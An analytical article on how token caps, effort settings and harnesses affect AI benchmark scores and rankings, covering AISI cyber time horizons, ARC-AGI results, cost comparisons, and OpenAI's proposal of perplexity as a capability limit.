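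On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. With feedback, a model learns that its answer is wrong and can try another, but someone asking a hard factual question seldom has the correct answer to check against. The starting point probably also inflates this gain slightly, because the published 64,000-token limit applied only to output, while the study counted input as well.

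A flat curve might mean that a model has reached its limit, or that something other than the token cap stopped it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) helps to distinguish these cases by classifying each run as correct, incorrect, or interrupted by the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of runs succeeded, 31.0% stopped because the model repeated itself, and 0.3% ran out of tokens, so raising the cap could have lifted success to 69.0% at most. On TerminalBench, 13.2% of runs ran out of tokens, so success could have risen from 65.8% to at most 79.0%. Neither maximum accounts for runs that stopped because of repetition but might have recovered if the stopping rule had let them continue longer.

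### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can improve a benchmark score in several ways, which McFadyen and colleagues separate task by task:

- *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs.
- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens it uses to solve a task within its reach.
- *Reliability* is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

The analysis covers the six benchmarks other than The Last Ones, which is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens on four. The paper reports the token savings as coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which convert to the following differences between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

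| Benchmark | Tasks each model could solve | Tasks every model could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | −75% | −60% |
| HealthBench | −49% | −37% |
| TerminalBench | −33% | −39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −19% | −22% |

Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so comparing each model on its own successes could hide a gain in token efficiency. The last column is included to guard against this bias. The researchers found no clear change in efficiency on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

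Reach and reliability overlap, so better reliability on a hard task can look like greater reach. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run has a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs. If its chance on each run rises to 50%, its chance of solving the task at least twice rises to 81%.

Efficiency is close to speed in van der Linden's sense. The regression gives each task its own baseline on the log-token scale, which corresponds to time intensity, and tests whether newer models use fewer tokens than that baseline. On four benchmarks, newer models had both higher ability and higher speed, so the two were positively related across generations. Xu and colleagues found a negative relation across their 138 configurations.

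In the seven-cap study, a low cap changed the order because the model that eventually did better also wrote more. A cap doesn't reverse the order in that way if the abler model needs fewer tokens. For example, suppose an older model would eventually solve 50% of tasks with a median of 2 million tokens, and a newer one would solve 80% with a median of 1 million. By the earlier formula for the effect of a cap, with s = 1.5, they score 4% and 14% at a cap of 250,000 tokens, 16% and 40% at 1 million, and 43% and 75% at 10 million. The newer model leads at every cap, though its lead grows from 10 points at the lowest of these to 32 at the highest.

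### Time horizons at different budgets

Evaluators often express an agent's ability as a time horizon, measured in human working time. AISI uses an 80% horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI estimates this horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, much as IRT does, but with human time in place of difficulty.

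A model's time horizon depends heavily on its token budget. On AISI's short security exercises, one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the corresponding doubling times as 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. Over a year, a horizon grows about 24-fold if it doubles every 80 days and about 158-fold if it doubles every 50 days.

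The highest estimates are uncertain, however. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the longest exercise as 12 hours, shorter than the 14-hour horizon, and only six exercises took eight hours or more. It also explained that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The July estimates use a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values, so the 14-hour figure probably depends a good deal on the penalty. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is more reliable because the suite has tasks of those lengths. The Decoder reports that in a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex also rose, from 3.1 hours to 10.5, when its budget went from 2 million tokens to 10 million.

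### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 security exercises and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum rose with the time a human would need, roughly as that time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. (AISI's rounded illustration, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, rises faster than those powers allow.)

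The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model in the tests behind the July account completed it with less than 30 million tokens, or about 25,000 tokens per minute of human work. If every task needed tokens at that rate, a cap of 2.5 million would cut off tasks longer than 100 minutes, while a ten-minute task would use only a tenth of the budget. A cap of 50 million would allow tasks of up to about 33 hours. Models can fully attempt the short tasks under either cap, so the lower cap mainly reduces successes on long tasks, which largely determine a strong model's horizon.

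This can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail long tasks for other reasons. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times as large should lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold, but the two AISI estimates rose six- and sevenfold. Token use per minute of human work also varies greatly between models and tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens each, which is at most about 5,200 tokens per minute of human work.

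Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost of running models rises. Models may take on longer tasks, or they may use more compute relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. AISI's larger budget allows both. For frontier models, the token cap is 1.25 million tokens per hour of horizon at the smaller budget and 3.6 million at the larger.

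The link between length and tokens also helps explain why average success rises so smoothly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the steady rise by looking at individual tasks. On any one task, a model's successes fall within a fairly narrow range of token counts. If 100 tasks had thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, each tenfold increase in the budget would add about 33 points, even though success on each task rose steeply around its threshold.

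### Which models change places

None of these gains shows that a low budget ranks models wrongly, because a gap can widen without the curves crossing.

Correlations in the study's appendix show that some of the models' curves cross, though the study doesn't list the crossings. For each benchmark, the appendix gives Kendall's τ between the models' release dates and their scores at the largest budget, and between release dates and the number of tokens at which success first exceeds 5%. Six models form 15 pairs. On TerminalBench, the first correlation is 0.867, so the newer model scored higher at the largest budget in 14 pairs. The second is −0.467, so the newer model passed 5% with fewer tokens in 11 pairs and with more tokens in the other four. In at least three of those four pairs, the newer model therefore started behind and overtook the older one.

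| Benchmark | Pairs | Newer model passed 5% later | Newer model finished lower | Minimum number of crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | 45 | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| FrontierMath | 15 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| TerminalBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 15 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 15 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The minimums for Cyber CTFs and SWE-Bench Pro allow for one tied pair. On HealthBench, the crossings go in the opposite direction, with at least three newer models starting first and finishing lower.

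These crossings may have little practical importance. Evaluators are unlikely to choose a model by the budget at which it passes 5%, and the curves may have crossed soon afterwards. On FrontierMath, 5% is six of a model's 120 runs, so a single easy task could decide which model reaches 5% first. The counts also don't show whether the order changed between two budgets that an evaluator might use. They are minimums, because they miss any pair that crossed and crossed back.

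At more realistic budgets, most of the evidence suggests that the ranking of models is stable. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each generation outperformed the previous one at fixed token budgets. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the network task rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations, although the full evaluation used 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens.

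But these comparisons are easy because the models come from different generations. A buyer is more likely to choose between two models released within weeks of each other, where the gap is smaller and a crossing would matter more.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes closer to that situation. With 2.5 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5. Each pair also performed about equally well with 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks.

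On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2's rank did depend on the token budget. On average it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in the comparison, so a ranking at that budget would have put it narrowly first, ahead of models that went on to get much further. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled, and it got only about as far as Opus 4.5. This is one task with ten runs per model, and AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular security skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

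Averages can also hide reversals on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of this is probably chance. If a newer model has a 60% chance of solving a task and an older one has 50%, the older model will still score higher in 26% of comparisons that use five runs of each. But if some of the reversals are real, the order of two models could depend on which tasks a benchmark includes as well as on the budget.

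An evaluator can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones, and the choice changes the gap between model generations. On Humanity's Last Exam, the six models solved an average of 41.7% of the questions with one run of 5 million tokens. With ten runs of 500,000 tokens, they solved 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. Older models generally gained more from the split. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, which makes the newer models look less impressive. On open-ended tasks, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that long runs had diminishing returns and eventually fell behind independent attempts.

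A very large token budget can reveal differences between models, but it can also erase them. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest security exercises on every attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the low cap partly because it still separates such models. On these six tasks, however, the cap separates them by how many tokens they need, since both can solve all six.

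## Frontier models compared at equal tokens, dollars or time

AISI sets its own token budgets, but many published comparisons of new models come from the companies that sell them, which often run every model at a high effort setting. In June 2026 Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued that such comparisons had hidden much of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 looked only a little better at maximum compute, but much better when both models used the same number of tokens.

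OpenAI's release figures partly support him. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" effort setting and gives 25 results for both models, excluding tests of long documents. GPT-5.5 did at least as well on all 25, but the median gain was only 2.8 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 58.6% to GPT-5.4's 57.7%. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens on that test, so the 0.9-point gain understates the improvement. On some other tests it was clearly better even at xhigh, with gains of 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 11.7 on ARC-AGI-2.

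A small gap at maximum compute and a large one at equal tokens are compatible if both models' curves level off at about the same height. Suppose an older and a newer model have these accuracies, where c is thousands of tokens per question:

older: 80(1 − e^(−c/40))

newer: 82(1 − e^(−c/15))

With 200,000 tokens each, the older model scores 79.5% and the newer one 82.0%. With 20,000 each, they score 31.5% and 60.4%. The newer model leads at every budget, so a ranking at maximum compute orders them correctly and misleads only about the size of the gap. In AISI's tests, by contrast, the gap between generations often widened as the budget grew, because the older models remained far below the highest scores the newer ones could reach.

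In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Brown recommends publishing curves of performance against compute instead of single numbers. He also wants companies to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the rules they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Performance at 20,000 tokens may matter most to a buyer, but assessing the danger of a cyberattack requires knowing what the model can do for an attacker willing to pay for millions of tokens.

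### Tokens, dollars and seconds

Brown concedes that tokens, dollars and seconds all have defects as the unit for a curve's horizontal axis. Companies split text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them. Dollar costs depend on the hardware and on batching (processing many users' requests together). Seconds can understate the work done, because a system can make several attempts at once.

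Comparing models at equal dollars instead of equal tokens can reverse their order. If the newer model in the example costs twice as much per token as the older one, the price of 20,000 tokens from the older model buys 10,000 from the newer, and the newer model's lead shrinks from 29 points to about 8 (39.9% against 31.5%). If it costs four times as much, the same money buys only 5,000 tokens, and the newer model falls behind with 23.2%. The two tie at a price ratio of about 2.75. These ratios are invented, but GPT-5.5 does cost more per token than GPT-5.4, so Brown's comparison at equal tokens favours it more than one at equal dollars would.

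A dollar figure also needs a stated service level. At release, OpenAI announced a standard price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, half that for work that could wait, and 2.5 times the standard rate for priority requests. A 10,000-token answer would cost 30, 15 or 75 cents respectively. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a fast mode produced tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the cost. A model might therefore beat a rival at equal dollars only in normal mode, and at equal seconds only in fast mode.

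Time measurements go out of date even when a model doesn't change. OpenAI reports that a better way of distributing requests among its processors raised token generation speed by more than 20%, which cuts the time for a given answer by about a sixth. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 by tokens or by seconds should give similar results, since OpenAI served both at the same number of tokens per second.

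Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, reports the average cost, time and output tokens per task for its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It calculates time by dividing output tokens by output speed. This works for a model that writes one answer from start to finish, but it would overstate the wait for a system that ran five attempts at once. If each attempt produced 10,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, the system would take 100 seconds, but the calculation would give 500.

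The right unit depends on the purpose. Tokens are useful for comparing versions of one model that share a tokenizer and a price. Dollars suit a buyer choosing between companies this month, and seconds suit someone waiting for the answer. The defects Brown describes matter most when an evaluator uses one unit as a stand-in for another.

### Equal settings, unequal work

Evaluators can avoid choosing a unit by giving every model the same setting, but models can use very different numbers of tokens at that setting. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested 13 models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Their medium setting allowed 8,192 reasoning tokens. Across the four model families they analysed, average use at medium ranged from 590 tokens for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 7% to 20% of the allowance. Some of that difference may come from the questions, because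 the families didn't all answer the same ones.

Raising the allowance from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 increased accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points, because the models used only 342 to 788 more tokens per question. None of them did eight times as much reasoning, so these results don't show how much they would gain from it.

Turning reasoning on had a larger effect, though its size varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 rose from 61.2% to 73.9%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 68.1% to 70.2% on a smaller set of questions. On the same 4,348 questions, GPT-5.4 was 2.4 points behind Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with reasoning off, but more than ten points ahead with it on. Preet and colleagues consider differences of about two points or more distinguishable from noise, so the two models probably did change order.

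Reasoning can't be reliably turned off in every model. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions when asked not to, using an average of 1,369 tokens on those questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no off setting. An evaluator who relied on the request instead of checking the token logs would have compared models that reasoned with models that didn't.

Giving each model a single budget for the whole exam doesn't equalise the work on each question either, because the models that Fan and colleagues tested worked through the problems mostly in the order presented. In long exams, the two DeepSeek-V4 models reached the smallest share of the problems. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work (spending at least 200 tokens on a problem or returning to it) on 4.5 problems in exams of ten. In exams of twenty, it did substantial work on 4.7 and no reasoning on 69% of the problems. A much smaller model,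 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, did substantial work on 9.2 of the twenty.

The models used more tokens on harder problems, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 in exams of five problems to 0.11 in exams of twenty. Fan and colleagues infer that the models didn't plan to use more tokens on hard problems and just kept going once they were stuck. When asked to plan their allocation, the models spread tokens more evenly but still didn't direct more to the problems worth most. A score under a shared allowance is mainly useful to someone who will give a model a batch of work with one budget.

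The clearest evidence that an effort setting doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model must work out by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost of each run, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100.

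| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

Higher effort usually cost less. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six effort settings, the higher setting was cheaper in 13 with the standard harness and in all 15 with the adapter. This is probably because a model that thinks less before each move makes more moves, and every move requires another request. With the standard harness, low effort cost 46% more than max and earned less than a third of the score.

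The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With $20,000, an evaluator could run Astra at any of the top four settings with the adapter, but at none of them with the standard harness. Across all six settings, the adapter runs cost half as much in total as the standard runs. ARC Prize also found that they were about 3.66 times as fast, and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. The adapter therefore saved about the same proportion of dollars and tokens, and a larger proportion of time.

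### Nine models at medium effort

*InfoOrgBench* ran eight of its nine models at medium effort and the ninth, Claude Haiku 4.5, at its default. The table gives each model's score out of 100 and its thousands of tokens per task on two families of tasks. Agents sort notes from several meetings in the first family and comments from a software project's issue tracker in the second.

| Model | Meetings: score | Meetings: tokens | Issues: score | Issues: tokens |
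|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.5 | 305 | 76.4 | 979 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.4 | 72 | 73.2 | 185 |
| Grok 4.7 | 53.8 | 184 | 62.5 | 490 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.0 | 85 | 65.6 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.7 | 47 | 60.8 | 146 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.6 | 57 | 54.4 | 187 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.5 | 45 | 53.4 | 160 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 38.8 | 363 | 53.0 | 848 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.0 | 147 | 50.2 | 402 |

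At the same medium setting, the model that used the most tokens used about eight times as many as the one that used the fewest on meetings, and nearly seven times as many on issues. Which model is better value depends on the kind of work. On issues, Sol led Sonnet by 3.2 points and used 794,000 more tokens per task, or about 248,000 per point. On meetings, it led by 27.1 points and used 233,000 more tokens per task, or fewer than 9,000 per point.

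The table shows which pairs of models might switch order at a fixed budget, but not whether they would, because it has only one setting per model. A pair might switch if the higher-scoring model used more tokens, as it did in 21 of the 36 pairs on meetings and 19 on issues. If the higher-scoring model used fewer tokens, giving the other model less compute is unlikely to help it catch up. Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is in only a few of the pairs that might switch, because it used a great many tokens and scored low.

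A reversal is possible but unlikely for many of these pairs. A user who kept average use on meetings below 100,000 tokens per task would choose Sonnet from this table, and one who kept it below 200,000 would choose Grok. But Sol at low effort, which the table doesn't include, might stay within either limit and beat both models.

It is also unclear whether Sonnet would catch up with Sol on issues if it used as many tokens. Three runs of Sonnet would use 555,000 tokens, only 57% of Sol's total. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times, taking the best result for each task raised its score on issues by about 5.6 points. A similar gain would put Sonnet ahead of Sol, but the researchers needed the correct answers to pick the best results. When they combined Terra's runs by majority vote instead, its score on issues was about a point lower than the average of the single runs. Sonnet's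 low token use is therefore an advantage for a user on a budget, but it isn't evidence that Sonnet would score higher with more tokens.

### ARC-AGI scores at a fixed price

To find out which models change rank, an evaluator needs each model's score and cost at several settings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which is designed for such comparisons, plots score against cost per task and connects each model's points at different reasoning levels.

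ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.0% at high effort for $1.04 per task and 92.5% at max effort for $2.33. A chart that showed only max effort would hide that the model can come within half a percentage point of that score for less than half the cost. A rival plotted at six settings on the same chart would look more efficient partly because readers could see its cheaper options.

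On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% at low effort for $1.68, 71.7% at medium for $2.39 and 72.1% at high for $2.74. Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 achieves 83.3 score on ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% for less than $2. These figures allow three rankings of the two models.

| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best listed score | 74.0% | 72.1% | GPT-5.4 |
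| Up to $2 per task | 74.0% | 62.2% | GPT-5.4 |
| Up to $3 per task | 74.0% | 72.1% | GPT-5.4 |

GPT-5.4 stays ahead in the only pair compared, although its lead varies from 2 points to 12. ARC Prize left out Opus 4.8's score at max effort because the model's requests timed out and it couldn't complete the test. At max effort, Opus 4.8 might have come first by top score, in which case the order would have changed with the price.

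ARC Prize left out the score for that run, although its leaderboard generally counts unfinished tasks as wrong. Under that rule, timeouts alone could have made Opus 4.8 score lower at max than at low. Leaving the score out is fairer to the model, but the top of its curve is missing.

The newest models are harder to compare by price. ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's best scores up to November 20, 2026, without costs or effort settings. It ranks some of the leading models as follows.

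| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 93.3% | not listed |

These six form 15 pairs, but their best scores alone aren't enough to count how many pairs would swap order at a fixed cost. That count would be especially informative here because ten entries in the full list tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so accuracy no longer separates them, though their costs might. Van der Linden's question about two people with the same score and very different times applies to these models too.

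Results are often missing for some settings, even for a single model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports results at only two effort levels, high and max. For ARC-AGI-3 it reports only high, because the testers ran out of time before the release. According to its notes, the leaderboard includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that. A strict price limit can remove the most capable model from a ranking when nobody has tested it at a lower price.

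The harness can also change the order. In July 2026, Opus 5 led ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%, while ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%.

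That comparison leaves the order in doubt, because ARC Prize made the public games easier than the hidden ones it uses for official scores. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 scored about 1.7 times as high on the public games as in ARC Prize's list. As a rough adjustment, if the same ratio applied with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the hidden games, which would put GPT-5.6 behind Opus 5.

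François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts it if the settings and the cost are clear. ARC Prize has since decided to report results from both harnesses. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches Astra's result with the adapter. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which would put it below Claude Sonnet 5.5's listed 72.4%, although the list doesn't show which harness Sonnet used.

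In June 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 4.8 at 56 on max effort and GPT-5.5 at 55 on xhigh effort. A one-point gap between two companies' effort settings is very weak evidence about which model would score higher at the same cost. Claude Fable 5 led with 60, but Artificial Analysis tested it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so that score belongs to a combination of models.

### Perplexity

If evaluators measured something that needs no extended reasoning, they could compare models without accounting for effort settings, harnesses or token limits. OpenAI proposed such a measure on November 30, 2026. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.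 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

If a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The model doesn't write any reasoning before it predicts, so the score doesn't depend on how long it reasons, and a token cap can't cut off its answer. A larger model still does more computation for each token, so comparing models by perplexity doesn't hold compute constant.

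Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, so that the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 400 for both. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is e^1.6, or about 5. If the other splits it into 200, its perplexity is e^2, or about 7.4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same result. The choice of text matters too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI tracked how well its models predicted its own code, which other companies can't use to test their models.

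Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it as a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success.

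The evidence on effort and harnesses supports the first objection. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points in the tests by Preet and colleagues, and changing the harness raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Neither change would affect the underlying model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do with time to reason.

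A company facing a limit on model ability, unlike one competing on a leaderboard, has a reason to make its model look worse, which is much easier than making it look better. For example, it could leave the kind of text used for the measurement out of the training data. The model would then predict that text badly but lose little of its ability elsewhere.

The third objection follows from the first. If a company could no longer improve its models' predictions without passing a limit, it could still train them to reason longer and use tools more skilfully. That would increase what they can do with a large budget, which is what Brown wants preparedness frameworks to measure. Perplexity may still be useful for tracking one company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But a safety limit has to apply to the system people will run, with the reasoning, tools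 and token budget they will give it.
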